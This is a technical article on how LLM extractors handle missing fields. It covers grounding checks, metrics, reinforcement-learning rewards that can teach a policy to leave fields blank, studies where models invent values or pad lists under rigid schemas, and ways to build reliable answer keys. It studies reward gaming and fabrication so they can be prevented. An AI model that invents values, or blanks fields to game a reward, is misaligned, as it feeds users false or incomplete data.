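# Null fields in document extraction: verifying absence and keeping grounding rewards from teaching models to leave fields empty

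## Why a grounding check cannot judge an empty field

Document extraction turns documents such as invoices, loan agreements and tax forms into data that software can use. Many companies now give this work to a large language model, which receives the document and a schema (a list of the fields to fill) and returns JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field's name, or key, with a value. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the extraction vendor LlamaIndex, uses one schema for all documents of the same type and gives every field a name, a data type and a description in ordinary language.

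Documents of the same type don't always contain the same information. Many invoices have no purchase order number, and Zhang and colleagues expect a null in that field, the JSON value that explicitly marks a field as having no value. A field that accepts null is nullable. It can also be required, because "required" means only that the key must appear. The *object* page of the official reference for JSON Schema, a language for writing schemas, gives the example of a required email address that must be a string. A record is invalid if that key is missing or its value is null. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to a feature that forces a model's output to fit a schema, tells developers to mark every field as required and to imitate an optional field by allowing either a value or null. The model must then write something for every field, and null is often the only way to leave one blank.

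Language models often fill such fields anyway. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that models reading regulatory documents defaulted to plausible values where the information was missing. OpenAI warns of something similar when the input is unrelated to the schema. An invented value is returned without support from the document, and in a database it looks like any other entry.

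The usual defence is a grounding check, which tests whether the source document supports a returned value. The check can search for the exact string, compare the location the model cites with the value's actual location, or use a second model to judge whether the value is supported. *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the string search for event extraction, in which a model picks out the words that denote an event and the words that fill its roles. One part of its reward checks whether each extracted span appears verbatim in the input and averages the results. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter test in their benchmark. The value must be correct, and the box the system draws around its source must overlap a verified box by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

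A string search needs only the document and the output, whereas someone has to write an answer key (reference labels for every field, including the absent ones). *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a Contextual AI benchmark unrelated to the other one of the same name, reports eight hours of annotation for each company filing under a schema of 369 fields. This is a strong reason to prefer the string search when training on thousands of documents.

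### From a check to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. The policy produces several outputs for the same document, a reward function scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable.

A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in work on mathematical reasoning. Older methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops the critic and takes its baseline from the scores of the group. Adjali and colleagues, who use a close relative of GRPO, give the formula for the advantage, the number that says how hard to push output *i*:

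advantage of output *i* = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a group has two outputs with rewards of 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.3 would give the same advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending only on an output's value relative to its peers. If all the outputs earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that document.

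Researchers already train extractors with reinforcement learning. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) trained a small model to fill schemas with a variant of GRPO in which an output's advantage is the share of the group that it beats. *Extract-0* (Godoy, 2025) scored each output by its average similarity to the expected fields, with zero for invalid JSON or a missing required field. Reinforcement learning raised the mean reward on 1,000 held-out tasks from 0.507 to 0.573. Both reward functions can check a blank against the expected value, which is unavailable to a reward that consists only of a grounding check.

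### The ten-field invoice

Suppose an invoice schema has ten nullable fields. The document contains values for six of them: invoice number, invoice date, supplier, currency, tax and total. It has no purchase order number, due date, discount or delivery address. Three extractors process the document.

Extractor A returns seven values, five of them correct. For the total, it returns the subtotal, which is two lines higher on the page. It also returns a due date thirty days after the invoice date, although the invoice states no payment terms. It correctly returns null for the other three fields. Extractor B returns the correct invoice number and total, and null for the other eight fields. Extractor C returns null for all ten fields.

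Every field has one of four outcomes. The extractor may return a correct value, or a wrong or invented one. If it returns null, the result is a true null when the value is missing from the document and a false null, or omission, when the value is there. Ferguson and colleagues separate invention from omission because invention can put false information into downstream systems, while omission loses true information.

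| | Extractor A | Extractor B | Extractor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or invented values | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| True nulls | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| False nulls | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Grounded precision | 5/7 | 2/2 | 0/0 (undefined) |
| Recall | 5/6 | 2/6 | 0/6 |
| Coverage | 7/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0 |

Grounded precision is the share of returned values that are correct and supported by the document. It is stricter than a string search, which would find the subtotal on the page and pass six of extractor A's seven values. It does not count nulls, so extractor B gets a perfect score despite missing four of the six values in the invoice. A reward equal to grounded precision would therefore push a policy away from A and towards B. For extractor C, the formula divides zero by zero. The implementer has to choose a score for that case, and the choice can make a blank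 form the best or worst output in its group.

Recall is the share of values present in the document that the extractor returns correctly. Leaving any of these values blank lowers recall, which is 5/6 for extractor A, 2/6 for B and zero for C. Computing it requires an answer key, since the denominator includes values that the extractor may not have returned.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct values divided by the sum of values returned and values present, which for extractor A is 10/13. No extractor can score above zero on a field that is always absent. One that correctly returned null every time would get 0/0, which many scoring scripts print as zero. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* reports an F1 of zero for mean and peak annual flow with every model, and interprets this as a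 sign of systematic invention where documents consistently lacked the figures. The count of invented values would be better evidence.

Coverage is the share of fields for which the extractor gives any value. Higher coverage is not always better. The invoice supports values for only six of the ten fields, and extractor A exceeds that coverage by inventing a due date. An extractor that filled all ten fields with nonsense would have full coverage and zero recall. The literature uses the word loosely. For example, the "coverage" reward of Adjali and colleagues is a form of recall.

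Benchmarks also calculate F1 differently. For both precision and recall, Zhang and colleagues count a true null as a correct cell and a false null as a miss. An output with every field empty therefore still earns credit for the fields that are truly absent.

### One passage against the whole document

Returning null is an absence claim, meaning a claim that the document does not contain the requested information. Returning an empty list is the same claim about a set of records, such as the line items of an invoice.

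One passage is enough to confirm an extracted value if it states that value for the field. A null is correct only if no passage states a value for the field, so confirming it requires checking the whole document. The credit agreements in Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark average 137 pages. A reviewer with a page reference can confirm a borrower's name in seconds, but has to read the entire agreement to confirm a null in the same field.

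Showing that a value is unsupported also involves the whole document, but it is easier than verifying a null because there is a value to search for. If extractor A's due date is 14 March, a program can look for that date in every usual format and report that it is not there. With a null, there is no string to search for, so the check would have to start from the field's description and work out what a due date might look like on this invoice, which amounts to doing the extraction again.

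Extractor B correctly returns null for the discount and wrongly returns null for the tax, but the two outputs are identical and neither cites a passage. A check that uses only returned values and their sources therefore has to treat them the same way, whether it skips, passes or fails them. If the check is used as a reward, failing all nulls would penalize the correct ones and encourage the model to invent values. Skipping or passing them makes null the safe choice whenever a value might fail.

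The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has the same gap. Annotators verified 16,534 pieces of evidence on its scanned forms, and 13,867 of these have a box around a value. Most of the other 2,667 are blank fields, where there is no value to box. The benchmark can still count a false null against a system's grounding recall, but only because it already has a box for the value that the system failed to return.

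Using a language model as the judge does not remove the difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes that an AI drafts from consultation transcripts. For pairs of notes that differed by a single error, they measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 for removed facts. Their explanation is that "an omission leaves no text to point at". They also cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test outside medicine in which models saw the original and edited documents side by side. The models caught insertions with an F1 of 86.2 to 99.5%, depending on the domain, and did far worse on deletions.

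These figures probably understate how well judges would do on a single field in a schema. The judges in that study had to decide whether anything was missing, whereas a judge checking a null "purchase order number" at least has a specific item to look for. Lists are closer to the clinical case, because if an extractor returns 40 of 55 line items, the schema does not identify the missing 15.

### The same null from different causes

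A reward can teach a model to under-extract, which means returning fewer values than the document supports. If outputs with blanks keep outscoring outputs with a few values that fail the grounding check, the policy shifts towards blanks, even for fields it could have filled correctly. False nulls also occur without such a reward.

Some false nulls come from uncertainty. A model may detect a value but abstain because it isn't confident enough to return it. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images, in cases where the model denied that a visible object, such as a spoon, was there. The paper used attention heads (components that weigh parts of the input) known to locate objects, and concluded that the model had often captured the relevant features but was not confident enough to put them into words. The study used photographs, and it is a guess that the finding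 applies to invoices. Abstention can also be what the user wants. If a stamp covers half of the total, a null is more useful than a confident guess, even though it counts as false when the answer key has the true figure.

Other false nulls are reading failures. Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those above fifty. On the long documents, systems dropped whole records rather than misreading them. The paper attributes this to models that cannot work through a long document in one pass and stop early. LlamaIndex's own product leads the paper's ranking, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. Ferguson and colleagues, at another company, also found that models failed most when the required output was long.

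Extractor B may have returned null for the tax because it learned that leaving fields blank avoids a penalty, because it did not settle on one of two tax figures, or because it never processed that part of the page. The output is the same in each case, but the fix is different. A new reward will not help a model that processes nothing after page 40, and a model that has learned to leave fields blank can still do so when it processes the whole document.

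## Deciding what null means and giving the model a way to say it

Null can also stand for different facts about the document. Suppose a consultancy sends a scanned invoice for an online training course, and an extractor leaves six fields without a value.

| Field | What the page shows | State behind the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order number | Nothing about a purchase order | Not mentioned |
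| Discount | "Discount: none" | Stated to be none |
| Delivery address | A course held online, with nothing to ship | Not applicable |
| Bank account number | A row of digits under a stamp | Present but unreadable |
| Due date | 3 April in the header, 13 April in the footer | Model unsure |
| Currency | "EUR" next to the total, but no currency key in the output | Key omitted |

The nulls for the purchase order number and the delivery address are true. The discount is zero, and a null loses that information. The account number is on the page but illegible in this scan. The due date has two candidates, and the null reflects doubt about which is right. The currency key may be missing only because the model stopped writing too early.

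These differences affect how much of the document a grounding check has to cover. A reviewer can read the discount line, look at the stamp or compare the two dates. Only the missing purchase order number requires a search of the whole document, but if the schema has one null for everything, every blank requires that search.

They also matter to whoever uses the data. In SQL, comparing anything with null gives "unknown" rather than true or false, and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. If the extractor stores "Discount: none" as null, a search for discounts of zero will miss the invoice, and so will a search for discounts above zero.

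### Older vocabularies for missing data

E. F. Codd, who devised the relational model behind SQL databases, thought one null was not enough. He published "Missing information (applicable and inapplicable) in relational databases" in SIGMOD Record (1986), and in a 1990 book he proposed one mark for missing values that are applicable and another for those that are inapplicable. On the invoice, the bank account number is applicable and the delivery address is not. The purchase order number doesn't clearly fit either mark, because the page doesn't show whether an order exists. Codd's scheme needed a logic with four truth values and was never widely adopted.

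HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) has a longer list, with fifteen codes for FHIR, a standard format for exchanging medical data. "Unknown" means that a value should exist but nobody knows it, and "not-applicable" means that no proper value exists. Two other codes are useful in document extraction. "Masked" covers information withheld for privacy or security, such as a redacted name in a contract. "As-text" covers information that is in the narrative but usually could not fit the field's format. For example, a date field cannot hold the payment terms of an invoice "payable on completion of phase two".

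Some of the codes don't fit document extraction. "Asked-declined" assumes a person refused to answer, and no code covers a reader who can't decide between two dates. FHIR's placement of the reason is a more useful precedent. HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* attaches the reason a value is missing to the empty element as a separate coded extension, so a date field never has to hold the word "unknown".

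### Null against an omitted key

The Contextual AI benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues distinguishes between fields that are present, null, or missing from the output. Their definition of omission mentions only missing keys, although an explicit null in place of a real value loses the same information.

Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex score an omitted key the same as an explicit null. An extractor that returned an empty object for the ten-field invoice would get the same score as extractor C, which wrote ten nulls. This is reasonable if the database stores omitted keys as null, but for diagnosis and training it is better to distinguish them from explicit nulls, because an omitted key suggests that the model never reached the field.

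Ferguson and colleagues ran six models on 35 documents, and only 107 of the 210 outputs were valid JSON that conformed to the schema. None of the 42 attempts at the company filings, which have 369 fields, produced a valid output. An invalid output fails every field, so the pass rate was 4.6% overall and 72.9% among valid outputs. Most of the values missing from these results are therefore missing because the whole output was invalid, and they don't show whether a model would have written null.

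Constrained decoding makes the model write every required key by blocking any token (a word fragment) that would break the schema. But when Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the providers' structured output modes, valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. All the providers rejected the résumé schema, and GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%. Provider limits change, so these figures may not describe current systems. Ferguson and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a model having difficulty can skip a field or write null when the schema is only text in the prompt, but not when the decoder enforces the structure.

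Other developers avoid null altogether. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model whose prompt asks for exactly the requested keys, with an empty string for each missing value. When users supply a JSON template instead, its placeholders are also empty strings. A model that copied the template without reading the document would therefore return well-formed output marking every field as absent.

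### What models write when the schema has no way out

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models questions that the input could not answer and varied only the reply format. Forty inputs were social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Another twenty were support tickets that recorded details such as the call's length and priority, with a note that the audio had no transcript.

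The model answered in one of three formats. The first was a few sentences of prose. The second was JSON with an escape value in every field, which let the model decline by giving "insufficient_evidence" in fields with a fixed set of options and null in strings and lists. The third was JSON without escape values, which required a sentiment from a fixed set, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. Since the replies were not in the input, any concrete answer was invented. A script could count the inventions in the JSON, and a language model judged the prose.

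The table gives the percentage of replies with invented answers on the posts.

| Model | Prose | JSON with an escape value | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

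GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that the schema is to blame. It invented an answer once in forty prose replies, never when the schema included an escape value, and every time when the schema had none. The column of 100s is weaker evidence for the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because eight of the nine already invented answers in at least 82% of their prose replies, which left the schema little room to raise the rate.

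The figures for Haiku and Opus in the last column are low because the models wrote prose instead of JSON. Haiku did this in all 40 trials, and Opus in 39 of 53. These replies were honest, but software that expects JSON would reject them. GPT-5.5 with an escape value was the only combination with no inventions and no broken formats.

Usman then enforced the schema in the decoder for five open-weight models, which made a prose refusal impossible but left the escape value available. All five invented an answer in every trial. In about 200 outputs, none used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, and twelve used it for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman concludes that the models decline only where declining has no downside. Controversy may also be harder to guess from a post than sentiment. Either way, making the escape value available did not ensure that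 these models used it.

A written instruction was no substitute for the escape value. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut inventions from 39% to 4% when they answered in prose. When fields were required, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, though with only ten trials each. It worked on phi-4, which went from inventing a value every time to returning nulls.

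The type of field also mattered in the support tickets. Without a transcript, GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, for instance inferring "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 trials and a quotation in none, because it could write "no quote available" in the string. A field with a fixed set of options, such as sentiment, leaves no room for such a disclaimer. But a type check accepts the disclaimer as the customer's words, and a reward based on string search would count it as an invented value, since the phrase does not occur in the ticket.

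When the transcript was there, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly, so their refusals were not general caution. The Claude models invented nothing on the tickets without transcripts, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts, so a rate measured on one type of document is a poor guide to the rate on another. All the inputs were synthetic and in English, and most of the fields were for impressions of a mood. The rates could well be lower for fields such as invoice numbers, where a model has less to guess from.

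### Lists with a minimum length

The document in Usman's test contains no answer. More often, a document contains some of what the schema requests, and the list has fewer items than requested. Barali and Paudel (2026) tested this case in *Padding to k*, using 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. Each contains between zero and six items of the requested kind. Eight open-weight models extracted the items with either no stated count or a minimum of one, three or five, which JSON Schema sets with `minItems`. In some runs the minimum appeared only in the prompt, and in others the decoder enforced it.

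If an email contains one request and the schema asks for three, Barali and Paudel count a list of one as correct, whether or not the output notes that the list is short. The extra entries in a longer list are false, even if adding them follows the schema. Given one such email, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, the sentence after it, and "Thanks, Alan".

On documents with fewer items than the minimum of three or five, 34.5% of lists were too long when no count was given. The share rose to 55.4% when the prompt showed the minimum. It rose to 90.1% when the decoder enforced the minimum, which is unsurprising because enforcement all but rules out a shorter list. The effect of showing the minimum is convincing because it did not lengthen lists when the document had enough items, and showing a maximum left the share of overlong lists almost unchanged, at 35.7%.

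Even a minimum of one makes models more likely to add entries to a list that should be empty. On the 105 documents with no relevant items, models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time with no count, 42.3% with a visible minimum of one and 82.4% with an enforced one. Barali and Paudel found such minimums in 7.7% of 9,542 real-world schemas, counting only lists of strings or objects. Minimums of two or more appeared in 0.3%.

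Grounding checks catch only part of the padding. When the minimum is visible, 46.6% of the extra entries appear word for word in the document, and when it is enforced, 65.6% do. A check for word-for-word matches would pass these entries, but it passes only 80.6% of the correct ones, because some are summaries rather than copies. Used as a reward, it would reinforce much of the padding and reject about a fifth of the correct entries.

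#### Two ways out, and what they cost

Barali and Paudel first added the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones" to the prompt. The share of overlong lists fell to 31.0%, below the level with no count. But the models missed 24.3% of real items, compared with 17.0% with no count and 18.2% with the minimum alone. The effect on missed items varied widely by model. Gemma 4 31B missed slightly fewer than with no count, whereas Olmo 3.1 32B's miss rate rose from 11.5% to 34.6%.

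They also let models write "N/A" in an enforced list, which cut the share of overlong lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. These are averages, and the results again varied widely between models. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Overlong lists without "N/A" | Overlong lists with "N/A" | Real items missed without "N/A" | Real items missed with "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 94.5 | 83.0 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
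| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 29.9 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 97.2 | 24.3 | 9.9 | 29.4 |

Qwen3.5-2B mostly ignored the option. With the option, Ministral padded far less but missed three times as many real items, apparently because it wrote "N/A" where the document had an answer. Ministral would look like the best of the three if judged by padding alone.

Pressure to fill a list does reduce omissions. Across the eight models, 8.6% of the real items were missed when a minimum was enforced, about half as many as when no count was given. Models can therefore find some of the items they leave out when they are free to stop. An automatic matcher counted the missed items, and it agreed well with the researchers' own labels on real items.

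Validation software can turn a correct short list into a padded one. Many libraries send a rejected output back to the model with the error message, which for a short list repeats the schema's minimum length. Barali and Paudel sent back every list below the minimum once. Among lists from documents with too few items to meet the minimum, the share with too many items rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 11.2% to 44.0% for Gemma 4 31B. They did not test adding to the error message that a short list is acceptable.

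Extra reasoning did not help either. With a visible minimum, Qwen3.5-9B returned overlong lists 81–83% of the time when it reasoned before answering, compared with 43–47% when it did not. In about 88% of the padded cases, a phrase search found mentions of the shortage in the model's reasoning, yet the model still filled the list.

Barali and Paudel tested only open-weight models, and every list entry was a single string. Invoice line items each have several fields, so padding a list of them might require the model to invent prices and quantities as well.

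### Rewarding blanks for unreadable text

Instead of changing the schema, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to leave blanks where text is unreadable. They blurred or covered parts of images of identity cards, receipts and other documents, and sorted the affected characters into three classes. The model should copy clear characters and write a space in place of each unrecognisable one. If a character is partly hidden but a person could still recognise it, the model should copy it and flag it as damaged.

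The reward is a weighted sum of three similarity scores, for the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final text. Each score is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

where the edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Two empty strings score 1, so a correct blank earns full marks.

In the paper's example, the word is "Beautiful" and the "t" and "i" are completely covered. The target replaces each covered letter with a space, giving "Beau", two spaces and "ful", nine characters in all. An exact match scores 1 for the final text. If the model guesses the whole word, two characters are wrong and the score is 7/9, or 0.78, even though the guess is right about the original document. Nine spaces would match only the two gaps and score 2/9, or 0.22. The score is therefore highest when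 the model leaves blanks only where the text is unreadable.

He and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, which brought its average score on their benchmark to 52.2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised it to 58.1. GPT-4o scored 30.2, but it had no training on this task, so the gain over the fine-tuned model is a better measure of the reward's effect. The score on clear characters also rose, from 49.7 to 55.5, which suggests that the model was not gaining by blanking out readable text. On unclear characters, the model scored 44.2 when only clear characters were rewarded and 61.3 with the full reward.

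This works because the researchers damaged the images themselves and then checked which characters remained visible. In a real scan, somebody would have to label the lost characters. A space is also a poor marker for a lost character, because in a name or an address software could not tell it from an ordinary gap between words.

### Choices for a schema author

A good default is a required key with a nullable value. Where the reason for a blank matters, the field can have a separate status, as in this definition of an invoice discount:

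```json
"discount": {
  "type": "object",
  "description": "Discount on the whole invoice. Copy the printed amount; do not calculate it.",
  "properties": {
    "status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["stated", "stated_none", "not_mentioned",
               "not_applicable", "unreadable", "uncertain"]
    },
    "value": {
      "type": ["number", "null"],
      "description": "The amount if stated, 0 if stated_none, otherwise null."
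    }
  },
  "required": ["status", "value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

For the training-course invoice, the correct output is the status "stated_none" with the value 0. If the page had no discount line, it would be "not_mentioned" with null. Leaving out either key breaks the format, so software can tell an unfinished record from a claim that something is absent. The schema allows contradictory pairs, such as "stated" with null, which a short script should reject.

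The studies above did not test a separate status for each field, so the argument for one is mainly practical. One encouraging sign is that, in Usman's experiment, Opus 4.8 responded to support tickets without a transcript by ignoring the required fields and returning JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Software can read such a reply if it is built to expect it.

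A status also has drawbacks. It adds a key to every field, and models already struggle with long outputs. On a schema with hundreds of fields, it makes sense to reserve the status for fields where the reason for a null changes what someone does next. An unreadable bank account number needs a better scan, while a missing purchase order number may need no action. The status also gives a model that avoids difficult fields more ways to leave them empty, since it can write "not_applicable" as easily as null. For "unreadable", the schema can include a field for the location of the damage, which a reviewer can check quickly.

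Every required field with a fixed set of options needs an option for missing information, as Usman recommends. Strings should accept null, so that the model doesn't have to write "N/A" or an apology in a name field. Barali and Paudel advise against `minItems` on any list whose length depends on the document. If another system requires a minimum, the prompt should say that a shorter list is acceptable, and a failed validation should not trigger an automatic retry that gives the model only the error message.

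None of this guarantees that a particular model will correctly use the option to report missing information. GPT-5.5 invented answers without it, Qwen3.5-2B mostly ignored it, and Ministral used it so often that it missed items that were in the documents. The author therefore has to test the chosen model on documents that contain the information as well as on documents that lack it, since a model that always returns null would get a perfect score on the latter alone.

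## Building an answer key that can be trusted about absence

To test a model on documents that lack a value, someone first has to establish that the value is missing. A null in an answer key may mean only that the annotator found nothing, whether they read the whole document or stopped at the page where the value usually appears. If the annotation form starts out empty, a null may also mean that the annotator skipped the field.

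Null is the least reliable label in many answer keys. If an annotator overlooks a purchase order number inside a line-item description and marks the field null, a reward based on the key will count the correct number as an invented value.

### How many null labels are wrong

The best measurements come from DocRED, a dataset of 5,053 Wikipedia articles of about 200 words each. The task is to find which of 96 relations, such as "producer" or "country of citizenship", hold between the people, places and things in an article. An average article has almost 400 pairs of these entities. Most pairs are unrelated, and their "no relation" label is equivalent to a null. To save work, annotators started with a list of suggested relations, mostly from the database Wikidata, and were asked to delete the wrong ones and add any that were missing.

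In *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) had two experts relabel 96 of the articles, checking every pair without suggestions. The new labels contain 3,308 relations, compared with 1,214 in the released dataset. The original annotators had kept 1,167 correct suggestions and added only 47 relations. Huang and colleagues explain that annotators mostly confirmed what they were shown because finding the rest would have required checking every pair, which the suggestions were meant to spare them.

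Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, relabelled 4,053 articles and estimated that 64.6% of all relations were missing from the original DocRED labels. The share of entity pairs labelled "no relation" fell from 97.1% to 94.0%, so only about 3% of those null labels had been wrong. Unrelated pairs are so common that most of the relations were missing even though about 97% of the nulls were correct.

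The same can happen with a rarely filled field. If 50 of 1,000 null labels are wrong and the key contains 1,500 values, it lacks about 3% of the values in the documents. If the key contains only 50 values, it lacks half of them. An overall accuracy figure for the key would not show this, so the error rate needs to be measured for each field.

Evidence on business documents is thinner. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, examined public benchmarks for financial entities, leases and personal data. They found reference outputs that included an item in one example but left out an equivalent item in another. They give examples but no error rates, and their company, Cleanlab, sells software for finding such mistakes. Their repairs included removing five ambiguous fields, such as "Action" and "Sector", from the financial benchmark. If annotators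 can't agree on what belongs in a field, reading the documents more carefully won't make its nulls reliable.

Receipts may be easier to label. When Barali and Paudel cleaned the existing labels for their test of list lengths, the number of items rose in 59 of the 558 documents and fell in 76. The number rose in 22 of 70 meeting excerpts but changed in none of the 55 receipts. Some of the changes reflect new counting rules rather than oversights, but a receipt leaves less room for disagreement about what counts as an item.

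### What fifty wrong nulls do to a reward

Suppose an answer key labels 1,000 fields null, 5% of those labels are wrong, and the reward is one point for each field that matches the key.

| Extractor | 950 fields with no value | 50 fields with an overlooked value | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns null | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Makes no mistakes | 950 | 0 | 950 |

The extractor that makes no mistakes receives less reward than the one that leaves every field blank. In those 50 cases, the reward trains the model to return null even though the document contains a value.

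GRPO can give these cases influence out of proportion to their 5% share. Suppose the policy produces eight outputs for a document with an overlooked due date, and two of them contain the date. If the outputs are otherwise equally good, the advantage is −1.73 for each of those two and +0.58 for each of the other six. When a field is truly absent and all eight outputs correctly return null, they earn the same reward for it, so the field doesn't affect the advantages. Once the policy has learned to leave absent fields empty, it therefore learns nothing more from the 950 correct labels, but the 50 wrong ones keep pushing it towards null as long as it sometimes finds the value.

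The effect appears in ordinary supervised training. Tan and colleagues trained the same model on DocRED's original labels and on their corrected ones, and tested both against corrected labels. Training on the corrected labels raised recall from 32.1% to 69.4%, while precision fell slightly, from 92.1% to 89.8%. The missing labels were also uneven. Huang and colleagues found that DocRED favoured relations that are common in Wikidata, and models trained on it were almost twice as likely to find those as the less common ones. If annotators regularly overlook purchase order numbers in line-item descriptions, a model could learn to ignore that location.

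A faulty key also distorts evaluation. On the same articles, one model in Huang and colleagues' study had a precision of 66.3% under the original labels and 90.3% under the complete ones, so most of the extractions that the original labels counted as wrong were correct.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested faulty answer keys in reinforcement learning. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote lists of acceptable answers, and GRPO rewarded a smaller model for giving any answer on the list. In one task, the smaller model had to give a number that satisfied a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. The lists contained 92.6% of the correct numbers, and the trained model reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% with complete lists. In a synonym task, the lists contained only 50.7% of the reference answers, and accuracy fell by 18.5 points.

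The synonym result is weaker evidence about missing labels than it looks. About a quarter of the answers the lists rewarded before training were wrong, while only about a tenth of the correct answers went unrewarded. The reference dictionary also lacks some real synonyms. The model could also avoid correct answers missing from the list by choosing others that were on it. But an invoice usually has one due date, and if the key lacks it, only null earns the point. Missing labels could therefore do more harm in extraction than in these tasks.

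### Reading everything or pooling several extractors

Exhaustive annotation is the most direct way to establish absence. Huang and colleagues' experts needed about half an hour per article, so having two people read all 5,053 articles would take around 5,000 hours, even though each article is less than a page long. The experts' agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion. A single reader would have missed more values, and even two readers can overlook the same one.

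Pooling reduces how much people have to read. Several extractors process each document, and people check every value that any of them finds. Tan and colleagues trained three models on three quarters of the articles, had them predict relations in the remaining quarter, and rotated until they had covered every article. Two annotators judged each new suggestion, and a third settled disagreements. On average, the annotators accepted 9.4 of the 11.9 suggestions per article.

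For the 1,000 articles reserved for evaluation, the team retrained the models on the improved labels and repeated the process. Annotators accepted another 6.0 relations per article, so one round had not been enough. Logical rules added some relations too (if A is B's sibling, B is A's), bringing the total to 34.7 per article. Huang and colleagues read 96 articles from the same part of DocRED exhaustively and found 34.5 per article. The similar totals are encouraging, but the two methods may not have found the same relations, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some may still be missing.

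After pooling, a null means none of the extractors found a value. If they all miss a handwritten note in the margin, no reviewer sees it. Running one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for using different ones. Chen and colleagues pooled ten samples from the same model, and the pool contained at most 55% of the correct answers. For an invoice, the pool could combine results from models by different developers, a pattern search for dates and reference numbers, and any values staff have already entered in the accounting system.

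Asking a model to review the finished key mainly helps catch wrong values. In Chen and colleagues' synonym task, two mid-sized models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong answers planted in a key but restored only 10% and 15% of the correct answers removed from it.

### Writing documents without the answer

A researcher can also write documents that leave the answer out, as Usman did with posts that had engagement counts but no replies. This takes little work and can make absence almost certain, because the writer decides what the document contains.

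The writer still needs an accurate record of the contents. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 of the consultations in their clinical-notes benchmark themselves, each with a list of the facts that a good note should include. When a model later extracted facts from the transcripts alone, it found 13 important ones missing from the lists for seven consultations. An answer key based on those lists would have wrongly marked these facts as null.

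Written documents also tend to be cleaner than real ones. The first version of Fox and colleagues' extraction prompt produced unusable fact lists for 10% of the consultations they had written, but for a third of a set of real recordings. The model sometimes turned garbled speech in the recordings into confidently stated facts. Similarly, a model that correctly returns null on tidy, invented invoices may fail on a crumpled scan. Written documents are good for checking whether a model invents values when there is nothing to find, but not for estimating how often it will do so in practice.

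### Deleting a value from a real document

Another approach is to take a real document that contains a known value and delete that value. The two versions form a deletion pair. The correct output is the value for the original and null for the edited copy. An insertion pair is made by adding a value to a document that lacks one. The value in the edited copy is then certain, but someone still has to verify the null for the original.

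Fox and colleagues needed such pairs to test whether language-model judges detect missing facts. They first considered using existing clinicians' notes as the answer key. A model compared 98 of these notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. The audit was strict, and one collection consists of deliberately brief summaries, but a judge relying on these notes would still often have been wrong about what the consultation contained.

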